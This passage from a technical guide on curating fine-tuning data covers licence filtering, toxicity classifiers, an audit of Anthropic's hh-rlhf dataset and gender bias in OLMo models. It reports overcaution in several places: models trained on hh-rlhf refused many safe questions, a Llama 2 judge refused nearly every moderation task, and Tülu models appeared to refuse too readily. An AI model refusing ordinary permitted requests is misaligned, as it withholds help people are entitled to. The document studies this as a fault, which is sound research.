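How much of a dataset to regenerate depends on which parts the original model wrote. The team kept AdvBench's 520 harmful requests but replaced the compliant responses with refusals written by a Qwen model. In a dataset of instructions with precise constraints, such as required keywords, a model had written both the requests and the responses. The team therefore adapted the whole method to five languages and reran it, producing 75,000 new pairs.

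The quality of the regenerated data varied. For most datasets, annotators graded a sample of about 50 entries in each language. They approved 95% to 100% of the regenerated everyday dialogues, but only 72% of the Italian instructions with constraints. Some responses broke the constraints, and some requests lacked the context needed to answer them. A developer who regenerates data should therefore plan to check it, particularly where a response must meet exact requirements.

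Xu and colleagues also regenerated data for Apertus 1.5, mainly to improve the model's behaviour. One safety dataset contained refusals of harmless requests and some harmful answers, so OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B-Safeguard wrote new responses and a Qwen model checked them. In a multilingual dataset that other developers had made for their model EuroLLM, some responses named that model. Three open-weight models answered those requests again, and the team kept only the non-English conversations, about 286,000 of the original million.

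Licences for open-weight models can also restrict how their output is used. Hernández-Cano and colleagues generated responses for Apertus 1.0's preference data with Llama 3.1 and 3.3 as well as Qwen models. If any Llama responses remained in the final training pairs, the name "Apertus" seems to break Meta's condition that the name of a model trained on Llama output start with "Llama". Generating the responses with a model licensed under Apache 2.0 or MIT avoids this problem.

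### Sorting every record by licence

Some developers need both a commercial model and a research model. In August 2026, Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, described a way to build both from the same data. They were training small classifiers that detect harmful prompts, and had gathered data from 24 public datasets. Every prompt went into exactly one of three groups:

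| Group | Datasets | Prompts | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial use allowed | 15 | 75,112 | Deployable and research models |
| Non-commercial or share-alike | 4 | 22,332 | Research models only |
| Evaluation | 5 | 6,802 | Testing only |

The deployable model trains only on the commercial group. Each record has a group label, so the team can easily keep the restricted data out, even after merging and shuffling all the records.

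The same prompt can occur in more than one group, so Cruz Filho and colleagues had to choose which copy to keep. If a prompt appeared in both the test data and the training data, they deleted the training copy, which would otherwise have inflated the scores. If it appeared in both training groups, they kept the commercial copy so that they could still use it to train the deployable model. This is reasonable if two sources really offer the text under different terms, but risky if someone copied a restricted dataset and put a permissive label on it, because the rule would then keep the mislabelled copy and delete the accurate one. When two datasets share many records under different licences, it's worth finding out which came first.

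Their groups depend on each dataset's licence, not on which model generated the text. In the worked example, the commercial group would again contain 140,000 records, including the 100,000 closed-model responses. Separate fields for commercial use, share-alike conditions and the generating model would be more useful than a single group. The developer could then change the policy by running a new filter, without tracing the data again.

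### What compliance costs in performance

The best evidence on fine-tuning data comes from Hernández-Cano and colleagues, who fine-tuned an unfinished version of the 8-billion-parameter Apertus 1.0 model on different versions of the Tülu 3 mixture. Decontamination alone made almost no difference. The table shows the results when they also filtered by licence. The means were calculated from their published scores.

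| Test | Decontaminated only | Also filtered by licence |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 0.538 | 0.391 |
| MMLU, strict scoring | 0.513 | 0.253 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.486 | 0.518 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0.479 | 0.501 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.353 | 0.384 |
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 0.547 | 0.542 |
| Mean of all 13 scores | 0.466 | 0.435 |
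| Mean without the two MMLU scores | 0.455 | 0.456 |

Hernández-Cano and colleagues reported an average of 0.443 before licence filtering and 0.417 after it, but those are the scores on BBQ, a test of social bias, and probably ended up in the text by mistake. The true average fell slightly more, but all of the drop comes from MMLU. On the other 11 scores, the filtered model did just as well on average.

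The MMLU result may partly reflect answer format. Strict scoring presumably accepts only answers in a set form, and the gap between the ordinary and strict scores grew from 0.025 to 0.138. If the filter removed Flan here too, the model lost many examples of exam questions with short answers, which would explain some of the drop. But the ordinary score also fell substantially, so format probably doesn't explain all of it. Training on a filtered version of another mixture, from the OLMo 2 models, gave a strict score of 0.325, which suggests that choosing compliant data better can recover part of the loss.

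Licence filtering also lowered the mean of six multilingual scores, from 0.474 to 0.456.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues do not report how many examples the filter removed, so the loss could come from having less data or from lacking particular kinds of data. Their policy did not cover closed-model responses, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of removing them. The 2023 Tülu experiment is more informative on that point. It found a six-point drop when the team left out the datasets containing OpenAI text, but the team did not test replacements from an open model.

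Cruz Filho and colleagues found a much smaller loss in performance from respecting the licence boundary, which they called "nearly free". When they added the restricted prompts to one classifier's training data, its main accuracy score rose only from 0.422 to 0.427, and false alarms on harmless prompts rose from 16.7% to 19.3%. The restricted data did help the classifier recognise prompts about self-harm, the rarest category, where its score rose from 0.573 to 0.645. These results come from a single run of a network with about four million parameters that only sorts prompts into categories, so they are weak evidence about a chatbot that has to write long answers.

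The Multi-SFT results look more encouraging at first. Baiamonte and colleagues fine-tuned nine base models on their collection and compared them with the official instruction-tuned versions. The Multi-SFT versions had a higher multilingual average for six of the nine models, by 0.6 to 2.2 points for the three EuroLLM models and by 8.6 to 15.9 points for the three Qwen3 models. They scored lower for all three OLMo 2 models, by 10.2 points for the largest. On the English tests, they scored higher for four models, lower for four and the same for one.

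Multi-SFT's large leads over the official Qwen3 models are probably not real. On Belebele, a reading test with four options per question, the official 8B and 14B models scored 28.4 and 23.7, about what guessing would give. The same base models scored 89.2 and 91.7 after training on Multi-SFT. The official versions also had the best instruction-following scores in their size group, so they could presumably understand a short passage. More likely, the test program failed to read their answers properly. Without Belebele and multilingual MMLU, where the same thing seems to have happened, the lead shrinks from 12.3 points to 0.5 for the 8B model and from 15.9 to 2.1 for the 14B model. Baiamonte and colleagues advised caution about the Qwen3 gains because they tested every version with its reasoning mode off.

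Official versions also differ from Multi-SFT in much more than licensing, since their developers used other data and additional stages of training. Baiamonte and colleagues therefore also trained each base model on the original English versions of their source datasets. They described this as a direct test of permissive against non-permissive data, but it isn't very direct, because the language changed along with the licence. Multi-SFT did better on the multilingual average for seven of the nine models, and the English originals did better on the English average for seven of the nine, a pattern that language alone could produce. The safety scores have a further problem, since the original AdvBench responses comply with harmful requests and the Multi-SFT ones refuse them. Replacing those responses would make a model safer whatever their licence.

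Pretraining comparisons have a similar difficulty. Nguyen and colleagues kept the model design and training settings fixed and changed only the dataset. In their 2025 results, two datasets with less certain rights had the highest overall average, with *MixtureVitae* close behind. The published version (Nguyen, 2026) reported that a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on *MixtureVitae* beat all the strong non-permissive alternatives on maths and code. But *MixtureVitae* includes a great deal of instruction and reasoning data, whereas the other datasets are mainly general web text. The result shows that a carefully licensed dataset can be very good, but licensing restrictions may still reduce performance.

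A more informative experiment would train the same model on four mixtures: the full one, the filtered one, the filtered one with responses regenerated by open models, and the full one with as many records removed at random as the filter removed. Comparing the filtered mixture with the randomly reduced one would show whether the excluded data was especially valuable or the model just had less to learn from. Comparing the full mixture with the regenerated one would show how well open models can replace closed ones as a source of responses. Each mixture would need several training runs, because small differences between single runs may be due to chance.

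A company may not be able to run this experiment lawfully on all its candidate data, because even testing what a CC BY-NC dataset would add to a product is probably a commercial use. It can still test the components whose licences allow it, but universities are in a better position to do this research.

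## Screening for toxic and harmful content

A mixture whose licences are all in order can still contain insults, sexual material and instructions for committing crimes. Toxic text means abusive, hateful, threatening or sexually explicit language, though each screening tool has its own definition. Harmful content is a wider category that also includes politely worded text, such as a request for help with fraud. What to do with a harmful record depends on how it got into the dataset and on what the response does.

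### Accidents, real requests and refusal examples

Some toxic text enters instruction datasets by accident. A template may turn an insulting forum comment into a response, or a model may generate a slur that no one notices. Fine-tuning makes a model more likely to produce the responses it is trained on, so a developer should remove these records or write new responses for them.

Toxic requests from real users need different handling, because people type abuse into chatbots and developers want the model to respond sensibly. An abusive request does little damage if the response is good, since the model learns to write only the response.

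Whether a response to a toxic request is worth keeping depends heavily on the model that wrote it. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) presents a million conversations with 25 models, collected from the team's public demo site. OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged a user message in 831 of the conversations with Llama 2 13B Chat and a model response in 53. For Vicuna 13B, the numbers were 15,925 and 13,463. A developer could probably keep most of the Llama 2 responses to toxic requests but would have to replace most of Vicuna's.

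Safety datasets include other harmful examples on purpose. They contain dangerous requests so that a model can learn to refuse them, and a filter that removes those requests also removes the refusal training. But some safety datasets are not meant for training chatbots. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) assembled 58,928 prompts, many of them about finance, medicine and law, to train a classifier that detects harmful content. The dataset contains both refusals and harmful answers because the classifier needs examples of each. Fine-tuning a chatbot on the whole dataset would therefore also teach it to give the harmful answers.

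| Record | Usual handling |
|---|---|
| Ordinary request, toxic response | Delete the record or replace the response |
| Toxic request from a user, good response | Keep and label |
| Toxic request from a user, toxic response | Replace the response or delete the record |
| Harmful request written for safety training, refusal | Keep and label |
| Harmful request, harmful answer meant for a classifier | Leave out of chatbot training |

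Sexual content involving children is an exception, and a curator should remove it whatever its purpose. *WildChat 4.8M Full*, a much larger successor to the original WildChat, excludes all 60,854 conversations flagged in that category but keeps other toxic material for research.

### How the screening tools work

The simplest tool is a word list, which a program uses to flag any record that contains a banned word. This takes little computation and is easy to inspect, but it misses harmful content written in polite language and flags harmless text that uses a listed word. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a medical article on suicide prevention, which a filter may flag because it contains the term "self-harm".

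Mendu and colleagues separate toxic text from "topical" text, which discusses a harm without promoting it. They estimated that 2.1% to 4.1% of the pages in large web datasets were toxic and 3.4% to 10.6% were topical. A filter that could not tell the two apart might delete more useful pages than harmful ones.

A classifier learns from examples that people have labelled and gives each new text a score, usually between 0 and 1. Detoxify, an open-source classifier that developers can run on their own computers, scores seven kinds of toxicity. Perspective, from Google's Jigsaw unit, and OpenAI's moderation model are online services. OpenAI's model returns a score for each category, such as violence or self-harm, and its own yes-or-no flag.

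The third option is to use a language model as a judge. The developer gives it a written policy and a record, and asks whether the record breaks the policy. Some companies and research groups have fine-tuned models, such as Meta's Llama Guard, for this task. A judge can consider context and follow a policy the developer has just written, but it costs more to run on millions of records.

Judges also fail in ways that classifiers don't. When Zheng and colleagues asked Llama-2-7B-chat to moderate messages, it scored zero because it refused nearly every task. Mendu and colleagues wrote a detailed prompt for GPT-4o, which caught 79% of toxic web pages with it. With the same prompt, Gemma 2 caught 23% and a version of DeepSeek's R1 caught 3%. A developer who switches to another judge should therefore retest the prompt.

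#### Comparing the tools

A filter's precision is the share of flagged records that are toxic, and its recall is the share of toxic records that it flags. On 491 web pages that experts had labelled, Perspective had a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.51, while GPT-4o with the detailed prompt had a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.79. Mendu and colleagues had refined the prompt to do well on these pages, so the comparison favours GPT-4o. On a test set from OpenAI, GPT-4o still had much higher recall than Perspective (0.91 against 0.55), but lower precision (0.72 against 0.82).

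The F1 score combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Choi and colleagues measured F1 scores, as percentages, for a range of tools. One of their tests was LMSYS's *ToxicChat* (2023), a set of English messages from users of the Vicuna demo. Four researchers labelled the messages by hand.

| Tool | ToxicChat | OpenAI's test set | Finance, medicine and law |
|---|---|---|---|
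| Detoxify | 31.9 | 68.4 | 0.5 |
| Perspective | 28.5 | 70.5 | 0.3 |
| OpenAI moderation | 25.4 | 79.0 | 0.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 53.7 | 79.1 | 71.1 |
| WildGuard | 70.7 | 72.0 | 84.4 |
| ExpGuard | 74.7 | 77.3 | 93.3 |

The classifiers that scored near zero are better than those scores suggest. The specialist test includes, for example, a request for ways to hide high "haircuts", the finance term for reductions in an asset's assumed value. Such a request is potentially fraudulent but not abusive, so a classifier designed to detect abusive language is unlikely to flag it. ExpGuard also had an advantage, because Choi and colleagues used the same method to produce the specialist test and much of ExpGuard's training data.

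The low scores on ToxicChat are more worrying for anyone screening chat logs, because its messages came from real users. A sensible approach is to screen for abusive language with a classifier and for dangerous requests with a language model.

### Thresholds and false alarms

To act on the scores, a developer has to choose a threshold, the score at which the program flags a record. Lowering it catches more toxic records but also flags more harmless ones. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) flagged messages with a Detoxify score above 0.1, while *sharetrawl*, a collection of 244,484 public chats last updated in September 2026, used 0.5 for the same classifier. Neither threshold is right for every dataset, so the best way to choose one is to label a few hundred records from the dataset by hand and count the mistakes each threshold produces.

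Even an accurate filter can delete more harmless records than toxic ones. Suppose that 2% of a million records are toxic, and that a filter catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 3% of the rest:

- Of the 20,000 toxic records, it removes 18,000 and misses 2,000.
- Of the 980,000 harmless records, it removes 29,400.

About 62% of the deleted records were therefore harmless. This happens because harmless records are so much more common that a small error rate among them outweighs a high success rate among the toxic ones. In general,

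precision = p·r / (p·r + (1 − p)·f)

where p is the share of records that are toxic, r is the recall and f is the share of harmless records that the filter wrongly flags. Here the precision is 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.0294), or 38%. If 6% of the records were toxic, the same filter would have a precision of 66%. Reducing false alarms helps too. At the original 2%, a filter that wrongly flagged only 0.5% of harmless records would have a precision of 79%.

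Reviewing a flagged record is often better than deleting it immediately. In the example, a person or a stronger model would check 47,400 records instead of a million. This review can recover harmless records but will not find the 2,000 toxic ones that the filter missed, so the developer should also read a random sample of the records that passed.

The *sharetrawl* maintainers screened whole conversations in two stages. A cheap model gave each one a rough score, and Claude Opus 4.8 judged those that scored 5 or more. The maintainers then gave Claude 2,000 of the conversations the cheap model had rejected, and it flagged one. This shows that the cheap model rarely rejects something Claude would flag, but it doesn't measure how often Claude's judgments are correct.

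### Published toxicity rates

The published toxicity rates for the most widely used chat logs are easy to misread. The table gives Yan and colleagues' figures for the share of messages that OpenAI's moderation model flagged in three collections.

| Dataset | User messages | Model responses |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat (2024 release) | 6.05% | 5.18% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 3.08% | 4.12% |
| ShareChat | 2.9% | 3.2% |

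Zheng and colleagues reported a higher figure for LMSYS-Chat-1M, with 54,427 conversations flagged, or 5%. They counted a conversation if the classifier flagged any message in it, so longer conversations were more likely to be counted. Sexual content was the most common category, with 33,968 conversations, and self-harm was the least common, with 863.

LMSYS-Chat-1M expects the true rate of harmful conversations in its dataset to be higher than the rate flagged by OpenAI's classifier, which missed many of them. The paper tests this with 110 messages, most of them toxic, that an earlier version of the classifier had not flagged. A newer version had an F1 score of 0.36, against 0.71 for GPT-4. The comparison is hard on OpenAI's classifier because the earlier version had let all of these messages through, but it shows that a rate from one classifier may leave out a lot of harmful content.

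Neither chat log is a good guide to how people ordinarily use chatbots. The LMSYS conversations came from a site where people went to test and compare models, and *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) found that users there tended to send adversarial and explicit prompts early on. WildChat's users did not need an OpenAI account, which may have attracted people who did not want what they wrote linked to their names.

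#### How much the classifiers disagree

The WildChat team ran Detoxify and OpenAI's classifier on its 2024 release. Detoxify flagged 8.12% of user messages and OpenAI's classifier flagged 6.05%, but both flagged only 3.73%. The two agreed on just over a third of the messages that either flagged.

Toxicity classifiers can even disagree about whether users or models are more toxic. In ShareChat, Detoxify flagged 4.1% of user messages and 1.6% of model responses, while OpenAI's classifier flagged 2.9% and 3.2%. Among the five chatbots, Detoxify flagged Claude's responses most often, at 6.4%. OpenAI's classifier flagged 3.1% of Claude's responses and flagged Grok's most often, at 6.3%. Claude's rates are less certain than the others because the sample had only 946 Claude conversations.

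Newer tools also produce different toxicity rates. On the same two million messages in *sharetrawl*, Detoxify flagged 1.69% and a small version of Llama Guard 3 flagged 4.80%. Claude flagged 6.15% of whole conversations in that collection, mostly for misinformation, which Detoxify doesn't measure. A published toxicity rate therefore means little unless the report also gives the tool, its version, the threshold, and whether the rate counts messages or conversations.

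These choices can greatly change the size of a dataset. The open version of the newer WildChat, *WildChat-4.8M*, leaves out conversations that either Detoxify or OpenAI's classifier flagged. It contains 3,199,860 of the 4,743,336 conversations in the full version, so the filter removed about a third. Deleting whatever either classifier flags is a cautious rule, but it combines the false alarms of both. (The full version remains available under restricted access.)

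### Deleting, labelling and rewriting

Deleting toxic records suits a developer preparing data for one model better than it suits a publisher, because other people may need those records to study abuse or train a better classifier. Zheng and colleagues left the toxic conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M and included the moderation results for each message, so that every reuser could choose a threshold. However, a careless reuser may ignore the labels and train on everything.

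Rewriting keeps the request and replaces the response, as Multi-SFT does with AdvBench's harmful requests. It works well for demonstrations but not for preference data, because once a developer rewrites one of two responses, the annotator's choice no longer applies and somebody has to compare the pair again.

Deleting a toxic response from the middle of a long conversation makes the rest hard to follow. Developers can instead cut the conversation off just before that response, or keep the response as context but exclude it from the training loss, as they already do with requests. The second option lets the model learn from the good responses without learning to produce the toxic one.

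### The audit of Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset

Anthropic deliberately included harmful text in its well-studied hh-rlhf preference dataset. Crowdworkers chatted with a model and compared two possible responses. In the helpful part, about 73% of the data, they asked for advice and chose the more helpful response. In the harmless part, they tried to provoke the model and marked the more harmful response, which made the other one preferred. Anthropic left "harmful" undefined because it wanted a variety of attempts.

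In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) hand-labelled the 4,200 preferred responses in a random tenth of the harmless part.

| Label | Share | What the preferred response did |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 11.8% | Refused for safety reasons or explained why the request was harmful |
| Unhelpful | 44.5% | Failed to understand, repeated the request or produced nonsense |
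| Harmful | 43.7% | Answered the harmful request or expressed harmful opinions |

Each response had only one annotator, who was also an author of the paper. When the team labelled 400 responses a second time, agreement was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.50 (0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). For example, one annotator considered a mild criticism of the Black Lives Matter movement harmful, and another considered it acceptable. But the number of harmful responses was similar in both counts, at 162 and 170. The overall percentages are therefore more reliable than the label on any single response.

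The requests also ranged from ones about violent crime to innocent ones, such as asking what the model would write if it were eating alphabet soup. The dataset has no severity field, so training gives them all equal weight.

#### Identity terms and needless refusals

The auditors also counted how often 50 identity terms appeared in the requests. "Muslim" and "Jewish" were more common in the harmless part, whereas "old", "young" and "American" were more common in the helpful part. A model could learn from this that a question about Muslims probably calls for a refusal. (Imbalances of gender and language need checks of their own.)

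To test this, the team trained GPT-2 Large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B, three older models that had not had extensive safety training. They trained one version of each on only the helpful part of the dataset, one on the full dataset, and one on the dataset without requests that contained the 50 terms. They then tested the models on XSTest, which has 250 safe questions that may sound dangerous and 200 unsafe ones. A typical safe question is "What's the process for terminating a contract?"

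| Model | Training data | Refused safe questions | Refused unsafe questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | Helpful only | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| | Full | 33.74% | 61.24% |
| | Without identity terms | 23.18% | 49.18% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Helpful only | 0.08% | 1.40% |
| | Full | 16.00% | 44.24% |
| | Without identity terms | 17.17% | 39.34% |
| OPT 2.7B | Helpful only | 0.13% | 0.98% |
| | Full | 25.95% | 62.54% |
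| | Without identity terms | 21.41% | 59.30% |

Training on the full dataset made all three models refuse far more unsafe questions, as intended, but they also refused between 16% and 34% of the safe ones. The team counted responses with phrases such as "I'm sorry" as refusals, so many of these were not refusals in the ordinary sense. Pythia, for example, responded to the contract question by apologising and saying that it did not understand, which looks very much like the unhelpful responses that annotators had preferred.

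A second test put each of the 50 terms into the same questions. GPT-2 trained on the full dataset refused 92% of safe questions that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, but only 30% of those with "young" and 20% of those with "older". These differences broadly match how often the terms appear in each part of the dataset.

Removing the identity terms reduced needless refusals in two of the three models, but all three also refused fewer unsafe questions. Some of the improvement may come from having fewer safety examples. The team didn't test this by training a version with the same number of examples removed at random.

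All three models are small and old by current standards, and a stronger model might learn a less crude rule from the same data. Their refusal rates are therefore a poor guide to how often a new model would refuse, but the dataset has the same faults whichever model a developer trains on it.

#### The defence of relative preferences

Anthropic's dataset has a reasonable defence, which is that a preference records only which of two responses is less bad. The usual way to use such data is to train a reward model, which gives every response a score r, by minimising

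L = −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where x is the request, y₁ is the preferred response, y₂ is the rejected one, and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Only the difference between the scores matters. If both responses are harmful, the reward model learns to score the worse one lower, but not that the other one is good. A "harmful" label on a preferred response is therefore not an annotation error.

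Anthropic's description of the dataset also warns against using it for supervised fine-tuning. Chehbouni and colleagues followed a common recipe and fine-tuned their models on the preferred responses for one pass before training on the comparisons. This step may have caused some of the needless refusals, but the experiment can't separate its effect from that of the comparisons. The data did make the models less toxic. GPT-2's measured probability of continuing a toxic prompt with toxic text was 54% after training on the helpful part alone and 16% after training on the full dataset.

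Still, the defence doesn't fully resolve the problems found in the audit. A reward model can learn to recognise good refusals only if its training data contains enough of them, and fewer than one in eight preferred responses were acceptable. The comparisons also trained it to score confused responses above harmful ones, which is reasonable for a dangerous request but not for a question about contracts.

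The audit's results are a strong reason not to treat the preferred responses as demonstrations. A developer who wants to use the comparisons would do well to also have someone judge each response on its own. BeaverTails, a later preference dataset, marks each answer safe or unsafe across 14 kinds of harm, then ranks the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. A developer can use those labels to select the pairs in which the preferred answer was marked safe.

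### The case against heavy filtering

Filters can remove the speech of particular groups along with the abuse. In 2021 Jesse Dodge and colleagues studied C4, a large web dataset whose creators had deleted every page containing a word from a public list of obscenities. They estimated that this filter had removed 42% of text in African American English and 32% of text in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of text in White-aligned English. The filter also removed many inoffensive pages that mentioned gay and lesbian people.

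Trained classifiers can have the same fault. Maarten Sap and colleagues showed in 2019 that models trained on common hate speech datasets labelled tweets in African American English as offensive up to twice as often as other tweets. If such a classifier filters instruction data, the resulting model is trained on fewer requests in that dialect and may serve its speakers less well. A developer can look for the problem by comparing removal rates across dialects and reading a sample of the deleted records. A low overall false alarm rate does not rule out the problem, because a small group can lose much of its text without noticeably changing the average.

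Another argument is that models need some toxic text in their training data to recognise toxicity. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in pretraining in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained versions of OLMo-1B, a small open model, on C4 plus text from 4chan, an internet forum known for its offensive content. They kept the amount of C4 constant while raising the share of 4chan text from 0% to 25% in five-point steps, and trained each version twice.

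Models that had seen more 4chan text produced more toxic output, as expected, but they also represented toxicity more distinctly. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect toxic text from each model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading. On average, the probes were about one percentage point more accurate for the model trained with 25% 4chan text than for the one trained with none, and the gain was larger in the parts of the model where probes worked best.

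Li and colleagues then used these probes to steer the models. As a model generated text, they shifted its activations in 30 places away from the direction associated with toxicity. With steering, models trained on some 4chan text became less toxic than the model trained on none, though toxicity rose again when the share of 4chan text was too high. Their explanation is that a model trained on little toxic text mixes its representation of toxicity with those of unrelated ideas, so suppressing one disturbs the others. The steered models also kept more of their general ability than models detoxified by other methods. The researchers did not recommend training on 25% 4chan text, a share they had included to make sure they found the best amount.

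This is good evidence against removing all toxic text from pretraining data, at least for a small model and this kind of steering, but it may not carry over to instruction data. Pretraining gives a model a broad knowledge of language, including language it should not use, while fine-tuning trains it how to respond, so a toxic response in an instruction dataset is an example to imitate. Li and colleagues also added billions of tokens of toxic text, far more than most instruction datasets contain in total. Their method relied on a later step to suppress the toxicity, but fine-tuning is often one of the last steps before release, and many developers who reuse public datasets never steer a model's activations.

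The finding applies better to toxic requests than to toxic responses. A model fine-tuned on abusive requests paired with calm replies gets some exposure to toxic language without learning to write it. This is only an analogy, since the experiment did not test fine-tuning on such pairs.

The 2023 Tülu experiments suggest that fine-tuning on data without toxic text does not make a model safe either. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on different datasets and gave each version prompts meant to elicit hateful statements about various groups.

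| Fine-tuning data | Toxic outputs |
|---|---|
| None | 82.6% |
| Code Alpaca | 92.0% |
| Dolly | 78.9% |
| Alpaca | 58.1% |
| OpenAssistant | 5.2% |
| ShareGPT | 2.5% |
| GPT-4 Alpaca | 1.2% |

Code Alpaca consists of programming tasks and Dolly of general questions, summaries and creative writing, so neither is likely to have given the model many examples of how to handle abuse. The models with the lowest rates of toxic output were trained on datasets with responses by ChatGPT and GPT-4, which often refuse hateful requests. ChatGPT itself gave toxic outputs to 27.7% of the prompts, so the team suspected that their models had learned to refuse too readily. A developer who removes every record with a toxic request may therefore delete the examples that teach a model to respond well to such requests. A model trained on filtered data is worth testing on both abusive requests and harmless questions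 that resemble them.

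## Checking for stereotypes and uneven representation

A toxicity filter scores one record at a time, so it misses patterns that appear only across many records. "The nurse finished her shift" and "The engineer checked his drawings" are both inoffensive. But if a dataset has thousands of sentences like these and few with the genders reversed, a model trained on it may learn to associate nurses with women and engineers with men.

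An emotionally aware response can still contain a stereotype. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people to rate a model's responses to requests about gender. Participants found stereotypes in 33.5% of the responses they considered emotionally aware.

### Measuring representation and stereotypes

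The simplest measure is how often a dataset mentions each group. A program counts words from a list, such as "she", "mother" and "Mrs" for women and "he", "father" and "Mr" for men. However, the totals can hide imbalances in particular contexts. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) found 7.7% more words for women than for men in the fine-tuning data for OLMo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Yet the mentions of occupations in the same data were mostly male.

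It is more informative to check which words accompany each occupation. A program finds the sentences that mention the occupation and counts the gendered words in them. Suppose p is the female share of those words and q is the share the curator compares it with. The dataset's stereotype score is then

S = average of |p − q| over all occupations

*How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) used this measure with q = 0.5. An occupation with 72% male words scores 0.22. The score ignores direction, so a dataset in which every job is 70% male gets the same score as one in which every job is 70% female. Counting words also leads to errors. For example, "The nurse told him to sit down" counts towards male nurses, which is why Gadhia and colleagues had a classifier judge the worker's gender instead.

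Another approach is to fine-tune a model on the dataset, then change only the group named in a request and compare the model's responses. Many such tests offer a fixed choice of answers, which makes them easy to score, but people mostly use chatbots for open-ended responses. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses three language models to judge pairs of full responses. The judges checked whether both responses gave the same advice, assumed the same ability and had the same tone, and whether either made needless remarks about the person's group. One training method did well on the fixed-choice tests but much worse on the open-ended test.

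### Gender and occupation in two generations of OLMo

Thaler and colleagues traced the link between gender and occupation from pretraining data to a finished chatbot. They sampled documents about 220 occupations from Dolma, the pretraining data for the first OLMo model, and found more female than male words for only 28 occupations. They then had three versions of the model write more than three million long-form responses about people in these jobs, and analysed the ones that contained words for only one gender.

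The base model, which had only been pretrained, had a stereotype score of 0.35, compared with 0.25 for Dolma, and its texts included even fewer women than Dolma did. The version fine-tuned on the Tülu 2 mixture scored 0.21. A third version, trained further on the preference dataset UltraFeedback, scored 0.25, but this time because it over-represented women in most occupations.

The instruction data may explain part of this change. In the Tülu mixture, the gendered words that accompanied occupations were 61% male and 39% female, a more even split than in Dolma. In UltraFeedback, the average imbalance towards men was 12.8% in the accepted responses and 20.4% in the rejected ones. If these figures are the gap between the male and female shares, the male share was about 56% in the accepted responses and 60% in the rejected ones. Training on these preferences could therefore have pushed the model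 towards writing about women.

This explains the move towards balance better than it explains the overshoot, because a model that copied a 61% male mixture would still write mostly about men. Thaler and colleagues did not train a model on a rebalanced mixture to test the explanation. They also gave the base model unfinished sentences but gave the other two versions questions, which may account for some of the difference.

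The stereotypes remained even when the models wrote about more women. For healthcare support jobs, the score rose from 0.02 in the base model to 0.37 in the preference-trained version, probably because about 87% of the workers in that version's texts were now women. Traditionally male jobs shifted towards women less than other jobs did.

#### The 2026 study

Gadhia and colleagues examined OLMo 3 after each stage of its training. They had the 7-billion-parameter model write 19,200 stories about workers in 15 occupations, with and without a university degree. The prompt stated the worker's gender for half of the stories and left it to the model for the rest. A classifier then labelled the worker in each story as male or female. It was right 90.5% of the time on the stories with a stated gender.

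The table shows how each stage changed the odds that the model chose a woman, compared with the base model. The last column was calculated from the odds ratios, for an occupation in which the base model chose women half the time.

| Latest training stage | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval | Female share, if 50% in the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.31 | 1.72 to 3.11 | 70% |
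| Preference training | 2.77 | 1.65 to 4.65 | 73% |
| Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers | 3.14 | 2.14 to 4.62 | 76% |

Most of the shift came with fine-tuning. The later increases are less certain because the confidence intervals overlap heavily. Occupation still had a far larger effect than training stage. The odds of a female character were 8.21 times as high for a secretary as for an artist, and 0.006 times as high for a carpenter as for an artist.

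When the prompt stated the gender, fine-tuning also increased the variety of content in stories about men by 0.99 standard deviations, but in stories about women by only 0.27. Stories about women were more varied than stories about men before fine-tuning and less varied afterwards, a change that counting how often women appear would not detect.

In both studies, later training made OLMo models write about women more often but left occupational stereotypes in place. The first OLMo base model under-represented women, whereas the OLMo 3 base model chose women more often than US labour statistics would predict for nearly all of 84 occupations. Both the pretraining data and the prompts had changed between the studies, and the newer study prompted the model to fill in details such as name and gender.

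They also disagree about what caused the shift. Thaler and colleagues pointed to the more balanced instruction data, but Gadhia and colleagues concluded that neither the 7.7% surplus of female words nor the mostly male occupation mentions could explain it. That conclusion may be too strong. They judged the gender of workers only from users' messages, but fine-tuning normally teaches a model to write the responses, which may well mention more women. Their word list also left out first names. A curator who repeats this check should count requests and responses separately, and should not expect the counts to predict what the trained model will do.

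### Who wrote the data

Uneven representation can also come from the contributors. Kilcher and colleagues surveyed OpenAssistant's volunteer annotators and found that 89.1% of respondents were male and their median age was 26. Only about 2% of the volunteers responded. The organisers expected active contributors to be more likely to respond, so the survey may describe the people who wrote most of the text better than the volunteers as a whole. They warned that the data was bound to reflect its annotators' values and interests, but did not measure the effect.

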